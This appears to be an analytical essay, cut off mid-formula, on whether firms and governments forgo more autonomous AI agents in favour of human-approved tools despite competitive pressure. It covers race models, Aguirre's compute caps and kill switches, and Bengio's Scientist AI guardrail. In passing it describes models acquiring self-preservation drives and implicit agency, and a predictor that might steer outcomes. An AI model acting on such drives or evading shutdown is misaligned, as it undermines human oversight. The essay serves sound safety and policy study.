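# When industries choose less autonomous but safer technology despite competitive pressure

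## What autonomy is and what counts as holding back

Restraint in automation means continuing to use a less autonomous system when a more autonomous one is available, or could be developed, at lower cost. Airlines put two pilots in cockpits where an autopilot does much of the flying, and many railways keep drivers although driverless metros have run for decades. There are three competing views of such restraint. The first is that competition eventually removes it, because a firm that pays for people it could do without loses business to a firm that does not. The second is that institutions such as regulators, courts and professions can make it last. The third is that less autonomy is often no safer in the first place. The dispute is relevant to proposals to build AI as a tool that informs or assists people who make the decisions, rather than as an agent that plans and takes many steps toward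 a goal with little or no human approval.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one. Capability is how well the system performs. They are separate properties, though they often rise together because people tend to hand over more decisions as machines improve.

A defibrillator delivers an electric shock to restore the rhythm of a heart in cardiac arrest. The least autonomous kind would only display its reading of the rhythm, and a trained person would decide whether to shock and do everything else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, describes two more autonomous kinds. A semi-automated model analyses the rhythm and, if a shock is needed, prompts the user to press a button. A fully automated model analyses the rhythm and delivers the shock without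 user intervention. All three kinds can analyse the rhythm equally well, but they differ in what a person must do before the device delivers a shock.

The button gives its user less control than it seems to. St John, the New Zealand ambulance charity, tells buyers that both kinds of automated defibrillator decide whether to shock, and that the button gives people time to stand back from the patient. A bystander with minimal training can withhold the shock but is in no position to question the diagnosis. Both the advisory and the push-button machine have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or carry out the action before it takes effect. But the person using the push-button machine contributes little more than timing, while the advisory machine relies on its user's judgement.

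Autonomy is also separate from capability in software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice about how much an agent does without its user's involvement. It holds the model, its software tools, the computer and the user's request constant, and varies only the user's role. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At the third, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, consulting the user along the way, and the user may have no means of taking over. A weak agent that runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must ask before every action.

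Under the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy its owners should allow, but does not settle it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the field has no standard way to grade autonomy, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most attempts to evaluate it fall back on capability benchmarks. A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that anyone has handed a decision to an agent. Asking who chooses the action and who can stop it before it happens is more informative.

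### Four tests

Plenty of technologies sit unused, for all sorts of reasons. A case is good evidence that an industry held back from autonomy for the sake of safety only if it meets four conditions:

1. The alternative was real. A more autonomous system existed, or was close enough that the people choosing could plan around it.
2. The alternative was cheaper for the chooser. There was a cost gap, meaning money the firm itself would have saved or earned by switching. Benefits to society at large do not create one.
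3. The evidence available at the time favoured the less autonomous system on safety.
4. The restraint lasted once the choice was live. Caution that costs nothing yet, or that gives way in the first lean year, is weak evidence.

Choosing a semi-automatic defibrillator over a fully automatic one does not count as holding back, because the buyer gives up no money. The Australian Red Cross shop lists the *ZOLL AED Plus SEMI AUTO Defib Bundle* and the *ZOLL AED Plus FULLY AUTO Defib Bundle* at the same price, $3,121. Buyers do have a more autonomous alternative. The FDA first cleared the semi-automatic version of this model in 2002 and the fully automatic one in 2012, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017).

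The research group AI Impacts used a similar test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but declined because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The four tests here also allow for harms that would affect the actor, so a firm that keeps a human operator purely out of fear of lawsuits still counts as holding back. Selfish motives may well be more dependable than concern for others.

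Many popular examples of restraint fail at least one test. AI Impacts' list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes nuclear power, airships, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans, but hardly any of its examples concern how much a machine does without a person. They are also shaky evidence about restraint in general. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) reviewed three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had investigated, and wrote that the biggest reason to doubt them was uncertainty over who could have captured the value. Geoengineering might yield $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in avoided warming for a thousandth of the cost, but no company can charge everyone who would benefit. Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier,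 but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more as a result.

Nuclear power meets the cost test better, since Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with it could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. It does worse on the safety test, because he also links restraint to thousands of deaths a year in some countries, which suggests that the technology people refused was the safer one. Current prices can also mislead anyone applying the cost test. Regulation and public opposition meant that fewer plants were built, so builders learned less and nuclear power stayed expensive. Restraint can therefore erase the cost advantage of the technology it holds back, and an observer who looks only at today's prices will conclude that the advantage never existed.

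Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a longer list, but some of its entries fail as examples of holding back for more basic reasons. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it, so they had not chosen to forgo it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them, not because of safety. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both risk and expense, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

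Maas, however, worries more about the opposite mistake of dismissing genuine cases. Weapons that states declined to build are less well known than those they built, and later observers tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Strict tests applied with hindsight would exclude genuine cases along with false ones. Avoiding this means judging the first three conditions by what the decision-makers knew and believed, which is harder to establish than how the technology turned out.

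### A decision rule

A simple inequality helps to sort the forces that act on a firm. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how any real company behaves. A firm holds back when

s < λ·Δp·H + k

Here s is the yearly saving from switching to the more autonomous system, Δp is the added probability of an accident per year after the switch, and H is the monetary harm from such an accident. The firm pays only a share λ of that harm. k is the yearly total of the firm's other costs from switching: penalties, the expense of winning approval, and sales lost to customers who dislike the new system. An approval that costs $1 million and lasts ten years therefore adds $100,000 to k.

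Suppose that s = $200,000, Δp = 0.001, H = $100 million and λ = 0.5. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so H corresponds to about seven deaths. The liability term, the amount the firm can expect to pay for the added accidents, is 0.5 × 0.001 × $100 million = $50,000. The saving exceeds this by $150,000, so the firm holds back only if k is greater than $150,000.

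One reason a firm might pay for only half the harm it causes is that it can't pay out more than it owns, as Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 exactly as it treats one costing $30,000. By the same logic, a firm worth $50 million that might do $100 million of harm has a λ of 0.5, even if every victim sues and wins. In practice, some victims don't. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) listed both the chance of escaping suit and the inability to pay among the factors that determine whether society should control a risk through liability or safety regulation. Regulation affects the inequality mainly through k.

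An earlier form of the rule comes from a dispute over whether a barge needed an attendant aboard. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. He held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether the same applied at night.

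Hand's formula is a standard for how careful an owner should be, whereas the inequality above predicts what a self-interested owner will do. The worked example's λ of 0.5 assumes strict liability, under which a firm owes compensation for the accidents it causes however careful it was. If the law made firms pay only for negligence, λ would be zero, because keeping the person costs $200,000 a year and prevents expected harm of only $100,000, so a firm that switches is not negligent by Hand's standard. For the firm to keep the person, k would then have to exceed $200,000.

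On these figures, restraint is not worth its price, because society spends $200,000 to avoid $100,000 of expected harm. If Δp were 0.003, the expected harm would be $300,000 and keeping the person would be worthwhile. But the firm would pay only half of that harm, $150,000, so it would still switch to save $200,000 unless k were more than $50,000. Liability alone leads to the wrong choice exactly when the saving is smaller than the whole expected harm but larger than the firm's share of it.

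All of this assumes that the more autonomous system is more dangerous. If it is safer, Δp is negative and the liability term favours autonomy. At Δp = −0.001 the term is −$50,000, and k must exceed $250,000 before the firm keeps the person, because doing so would cost $200,000 a year and expose the firm to more lawsuits. This can happen wherever people are poor at operating or supervising machines. The sign of Δp is often disputed, since a system that nobody has deployed has no accident record.

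### Why firms that want common restraint may still defect

The inequality treats a firm as if it were alone. Rivals change the sum, because a firm that switches can cut its prices and take customers from those that have not. Keep the figures of the worked example, set k to zero, and assume that once all of a firm's rivals have switched, competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The firm's yearly profit then changes, relative to a market in which everyone keeps the person, as follows:

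| | Rivals keep the person | Rivals switch |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the person | $0 | −$200,000 |
| Firm switches | +$150,000 | −$50,000 |

Switching leaves the firm $150,000 better off in either column. So every firm switches, and each ends up $50,000 worse off than if all had held back, with lower prices and higher accident costs. This happens even if every manager is careful and well informed.

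Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, found the pattern in ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, a player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers could see he did not. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets when they vote by secret ballot.

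Partial agreements can sometimes work. In Schelling's general version of the problem, there is a smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else carries on, although those who stay out gain more. The size of that group depends on how much damage outsiders can do. If enough whaling ships hunt without limit, the rest will not profit from restraint, however many of them there are. A similar problem arises in a market where one newcomer could serve most of the customers, so a pact there has to bind firms that do not exist yet.

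Discussion between firms does not solve the problem either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce the consumer spending they all depend on. The harm is lost demand rather than accidents, but the incentives have the same structure. Each firm keeps its whole cost saving but, with N firms in the market, bears only 1/N of the lost revenue. Each therefore profits from automating beyond the jointly best level whatever the others do, so no non-binding agreement holds, even when every firm foresees the result. The excess automation grows with the number of competitors and disappears for a monopolist. The incentives would be similar if one firm's crash frightened customers away from a whole industry, since the firm responsible would bear only part of the loss.

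A firm that holds back alone may go out of business before its caution is proved right. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies Schelling's framework to competing firms and stresses that the market eliminates those that keep costly practices while their rivals expand. Some writers extend this selection argument to races between AI developers.

A cost that falls on every firm that switches changes the outcome. In the table, any penalty above $150,000 makes keeping the person the better choice in both columns, and no firm then loses customers by doing so. Managers who would never hold back alone could sincerely lobby for such a rule. Their support would not show that the rule serves the public, because for each firm it binds, customers would forgo $200,000 in lower prices to prevent $100,000 in accident harm.

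## The view that competition wears restraint away

A modest penalty might stop a firm from defecting for $150,000 a year, but the argument that competition ends restraint depends on that reward growing as machines improve, until no plausible penalty is large enough. The independent researcher Gwern gives the best-known version in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay defines a tool as a system that only computes answers, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that users of such tools will lose to users of agents because agents save the time a person spends on each decision and also become more intelligent.

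### The cost of waiting for a person

The argument about time rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only one part speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes m times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer causes half of the delay. However fast the algorithm becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

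If a machine takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, dropping the approval makes the process only 11% faster. If the machine takes one minute, dropping the approval doubles the speed, and if the machine takes six seconds, the process becomes eleven times as fast. In the decision rule above, s rises with every improvement in the machine, so a k that was once large enough eventually becomes too small. Gwern adds that a firm may then accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

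How much this matters depends on how much a delay hurts the firm. A trading firm loses money over delays of milliseconds, whereas a clinic that reads scans overnight gains little from having them a minute earlier. A firm can also avoid delays by hiring more people to approve decisions in parallel, though it then spends more on wages.

People may also stop contributing anything useful to the work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. If the same happens in an industry, there is no longer a safety or economic argument for keeping the person.

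### Whether agents become more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that an agent can match any tool because it can always choose to only answer questions. It can also do better wherever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for its exploration to pay off.

Many of the useful actions happen inside the machine, where nobody outside would notice them. A system can choose which parts of a question to concentrate on, how long to compute and when to consult a database. During training it can ask for the examples it would learn most from. Gwern cites a toy problem in which this reduces the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), up to constant factors. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. Learning systems can also search for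 better ways to design other learning systems.

Agents can learn by acting in an environment. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in those records. Experts also avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from their records learns little about what to do after one. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

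Current models are evidence for part of this. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the coding-software company trained its model to answer easy problems quickly and to keep thinking about hard ones until it finds a satisfying answer. *Behold Mythos!* lists a similar ability for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which can also use software tools and run several subordinate agents in parallel.

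But much of this intelligence is available without giving up human approval. A model can choose how long to think before recommending a drug and still leave the decision to the doctor. Gwern calls any system that chooses its own computations an "agent", while autonomy here means taking actions that take effect without a person's approval. The two coincide when a system has to act on the world to learn, for instance by running experiments, because waiting for approval then slows the learning as well as the work. In other cases, Gwern's second argument is as much a reason to expect better tools as to expect agents.

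YouTube's recommendations fall in between. The company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to account for a recommendation's later effects. Gwern quotes the lead author calling it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Viewers could still turn down a recommendation, but the new system was better at leading them away from familiar videos.

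### A race that nobody wants to lose

In the earlier worked example, firms defected partly because they bore only half of the harm they caused. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that competitors may cut safety even when they would lose everything they value in a disaster.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

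In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of about ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

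Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into them gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
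| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill always reduce the risk. Adding teams increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

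Human approval is such a precaution whenever skipping it makes a team faster. The percentages are only illustrative, because the model has a single race with a single prize and no regulator, customers or second chance. An airline that removes a pilot still has to compete with other airlines, so the earlier table of price competition describes most industries better. The race model fits AI developers or armed forces that expect whoever succeeds first to gain a lasting advantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such rivals merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce the number of teams or the enmity between them.

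### How much growth is at stake

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated what a whole economy might gain from agents. He compared two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never works independently. In Agent World, AI systems can also replace human workers and researchers, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware. The two economies produce output Y as follows:

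Tool World: Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A·(L + ω·N))^(1−α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and α is 0.35. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. Research raises A in both worlds. AI tools make a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while an autonomous AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

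Sytsma acknowledges that many of these values are guesses, so he ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2% of the runs, where agents were inefficient and short of computing power, Tool World grew faster by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

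A minority of runs with explosive growth pull the average up considerably. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. Growth also barely improved where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, whereas by 2045 economies in which they made up at least 90% were growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World. If that is right, limited use of agents gives up most of the benefit, and the temptation to go further increases with each step.

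Much of the gap follows from the set-up. Sytsma has the human population limit growth in Tool World and removes that limit in Agent World, so he calls faster growth there unsurprising. He also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes, that the economy adjusts without friction, and that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. No agent causes an accident in any run, so in the terms of the decision rule, Sytsma estimates the saving while setting Δp to zero.

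Sytsma calculates that, to make up for Tool World's slower growth, its omitted benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP over the whole period to 2045, depending on the attitude to risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. But he also finds that enabling agents to begin multiplying themselves a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, which gives governments a strong reason to hurry.

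### Who receives the gain

The RAND figures are a poor guide to any one firm's cost gap because Sytsma models an aggregate economy, without competing firms. A firm's gain from switching can differ from the economy's. Part of the growth in Agent World comes from ideas that make everyone more productive, and the firm whose agents discover an idea may capture only a fraction of its value, as with geoengineering. Firms may also switch when the economy gains nothing, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of excess automation.

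Economic growth matters more to governments than to firms, because governments tax it and can turn it into military power. Sytsma notes that a country that adopted agents could grow far faster than one that did not, though he did not model trade or rivalry between them. A government that requires human approval might then have to choose, like a cautious firm, between keeping its rule and falling behind. Competition could weaken the rules that restrain firms even if firms' behaviour stays the same for years.

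### Whether specialised tools are enough

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether intelligence and agency have to go together. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he compares intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no goals. He observed that developers of language models used the vast majority of their computation to teach the models to predict how a text continues, and that this produced general problem-solvers whose intelligence any agent, human or artificial, could use. On this account, a much smaller addition turns the large model into an agent, so someone who wants only the intelligence can leave the addition out.

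Barak's description of where the computation goes no longer fits all leading systems. Cursor spent more computation training Composer 1.5 after the prediction stage than during it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from later training, mostly reinforcement learning. This supports Gwern's claim that learning from the results of actions produces intelligence that prediction alone does not.

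The specialisation argument still holds in a weaker form, since a model trained by reinforcement learning can give its answer to a person and stop there. But this does not remove the delay of waiting for that person to act. Barak accepts that an AI agent can use the same forklift, and a rival who allows this gets the same intelligence without waiting for a human driver. Keeping AI as a tool, as some safety proposals recommend, would therefore cost money wherever delay or labour is expensive.

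### What would count against the view

Gwern allows that law and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure will always be there. No history could refute this claim taken literally, since any collapse of restraint would confirm it and restraint that has lasted so far could still collapse later. The historical cases can test the stronger claim that firms adopt a more autonomous system once it works and costs less, and that any rules in their way do not last.

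A counterexample to that claim has to pass the four tests set out earlier, and the cost gap should also have widened while the restraint held. Gwern expects firms to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", so an industry that kept people because its machines were poor does not count. The restraint also has to last long enough for firms to replace their machines and for a firm that abandons restraint to take customers from the rest, so an industry that kept people only for a few years between equipment purchases does not count either.

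It also matters whether the person still decides anything. Gwern expects overseers to lose their skills and check less as they come to trust the machine, until they approve whatever it proposes. A crew could stay the same size and still have less control than it appears to, like the person who presses the button on a defibrillator. The evidence has to include what people did when they disagreed with the machine and whether they could still do the job without it.

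If a law barred every firm from switching to a more autonomous technology, it is unsurprising that none did. Whether the law survived lobbying by firms that stood to save money is more informative. Competitors outside the law's reach are a harder test, because a domestic law cannot stop a foreign firm or a hostile army from switching first. Restraint that has never faced such a rival is evidence against the view that competition wears restraint away only in markets sheltered from those rivals.

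## The view that AI can be kept as a tool

People who want to keep AI as a tool disagree about which part of an agent to leave out. The simplest proposal leaves out only the last step, in which the system acts. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the definitions that *Tools versus agents* quotes, both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool describes A to its user, along with the likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well.

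Suppose someone asks an AI how to prevent human suffering, and it calculates two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, whereas a tool's user can read both and reject the first. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which he calls Google Maps far more intelligent than himself at planning routes, but sees no goal that it is trying to achieve.

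This protects people only if they can recognise a bad plan. Most drivers would notice a route that ran through a lake, but few patients could find a flaw in the design of a new drug.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that general-purpose agents were worth building. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could become as capable as any single mind without any part of it having broad goals. Agents would be one kind of product among many. People could guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps, so Drexler did not expect oversight to slow it down.

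In the decision rule's terms, Drexler argued that s is small, at least for strategic decisions, which he thought competition gave firms little reason to hand over to AI. His scheme covers routine work less fully. A service with a narrow task can still run all day without anyone approving its actions, and the firm that uses it saves on wages.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The large AI companies have not shared Drexler's doubts. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reported that they were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Aguirre, a physicist associated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to intervene. He locates the danger where three properties meet:

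- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, and image classifiers do not.
- **Generality.** It can do a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. The language model GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
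- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and GPT-4 does not.

Systems with one or two of these properties remain legal, but those with two face stricter rules. The rules rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

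| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use and the risk |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
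| Any number, but above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The scheme puts the burden of proof on developers, because a system that is strong in all three properties stays off the market if the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. It also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous. A capable chatbot might therefore count as an agent even though its developer sells it as a tool, and it is unclear whether a law can reliably distinguish tools from agents.

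### A guarantee with a number

Some of the systems Aguirre would permit can still be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger. For tools, he wants people to make the important decisions themselves, and developers to guarantee limits on what a system can do wherever it acts on its own. A guarantee means a probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example as the mean time between failures.

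Even a low failure rate matters because AI systems run so often. If a shutdown command fails once in a million attempts, and operators around the world issue 10,000 a day, one will fail about every hundred days.

It is also hard to establish by testing. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use. Aguirre hopes to avoid this with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as always obeying a shutdown command. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. He expects AI to help extend the method to the software that surrounds an AI model, and perhaps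 to the model itself, but calls this plan very ambitious.

### How Aguirre would enforce the limits

Keep the Future Human proposes two caps on computation as a backstop in its enforcement chapter, *How to not build AGI*. Training could use at most 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications), and a running system could perform at most 10^20 a second. The caps apply to computation because software is easy to copy, while only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

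Leading models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train when Aguirre wrote, so the first cap allowed ten to a hundred times more. The second cap is tighter for some tasks than for others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. But he also estimates that OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 10^20 operations a second to solve abstract puzzles at human speed. The cap would therefore limit o3 to roughly human speed on such puzzles.

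Chips could help enforce the caps with security features like those that make a stolen phone useless. A chip could report its location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Aguirre suggests that the United States first ask companies to pause training runs above the cap, while warning other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and deny advanced hardware to countries that stayed out.

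This is a serious answer to the problem of rivals beyond the reach of domestic law, because a foreign developer would need the same chips. However, it does not give governments a reason to forgo superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that at least China and the United States must each decide independently not to build it. The agency would then assure each that the other was complying.

Companies would also face strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Any one of the firms responsible could have to pay all the damages. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

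In the decision rule, strict liability raises λ for firms that would otherwise pay nothing because they had taken reasonable care. But it can't make a firm pay more than it owns, and the damage from the disasters that worry Aguirre would exceed any company's assets. Personal penalties such as prison sentences help because they add to k and still apply if the firm goes bankrupt. Aguirre considers liability the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. He values it mainly because legislators could introduce it quickly, before a licensing system is ready.

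He admits other weaknesses. As chips improve, ever smaller clusters will reach the thresholds. Better algorithms may force regulators to lower the caps, or may make computation a poor measure of danger. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without full AGI, his term for systems that match or exceed top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Scientists with excellent tools could make most of the same discoveries. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and that this would be a real loss. But he argues that humanity can still build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, whereas it may be unable to undo a disaster. People who die of those diseases in the meantime would not benefit from the later systems.

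Sytsma's simulations suggest a larger loss. The comparison is rough because Aguirre would allow narrow autonomous systems and general agents of limited ability, and Tool World has neither. But the extra growth in the simulations depended on agents doing a large share of research, so allowing a few agents might not recover much of that growth.

The restrictions would not remove every danger either. Tools could still help criminals design chemical weapons or impersonate people, and could produce entertainment that manipulates each viewer individually. Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years. When he asks whether society can manage such tools, his answer is "a clear...maybe".

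### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A machine that only answers questions can still influence what people do, so leaving out the last step in Karnofsky's definition may not be enough. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the problem to how developers train AI. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people rate highly, which favours answers for their effect on the reader. The result could be what Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

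Their alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor. Given some context x and a statement y, it outputs the probability that y is true. Training pushes this output towards

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the starting probabilities, which favour simpler explanations of the world, and D_n is a fixed collection of n observations. P_n is the posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after taking all n observations into account.

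This design differs from an ordinary language model in how its data are prepared. Labels mark direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as something that somebody said. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the society made the claim. The Predictor must separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and should give it a very low probability because it fits badly with the other evidence. The Predictor learns what would explain why people said something, rather than what they would say next, as an ordinary model does. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor also assigns probabilities to these, which gives people some reasoning to inspect.

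Bengio and colleagues don't expect the Predictor to steer the world, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. By contrast, a system that forecasts bank failures could be trained in a way that does reward such effects. A published forecast of failure can start a run on the bank and make itself true, so if developers kept whichever version proved most accurate after publication, they might select one that causes failures. Under the Scientist AI rules, developers may choose between versions only by how well they fit the fixed data. They can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, but nothing in training favours one outcome over another.

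A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't, then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the two. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of about 0.70 in log-odds, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%, an increase of about 0.41. The threshold therefore needs to be chosen carefully where the danger is already high. Bengio and colleagues say designers must also check separately for the risk that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable one.

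### How strong the safety argument is

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, namely one that keeps judging harmful answers safe. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

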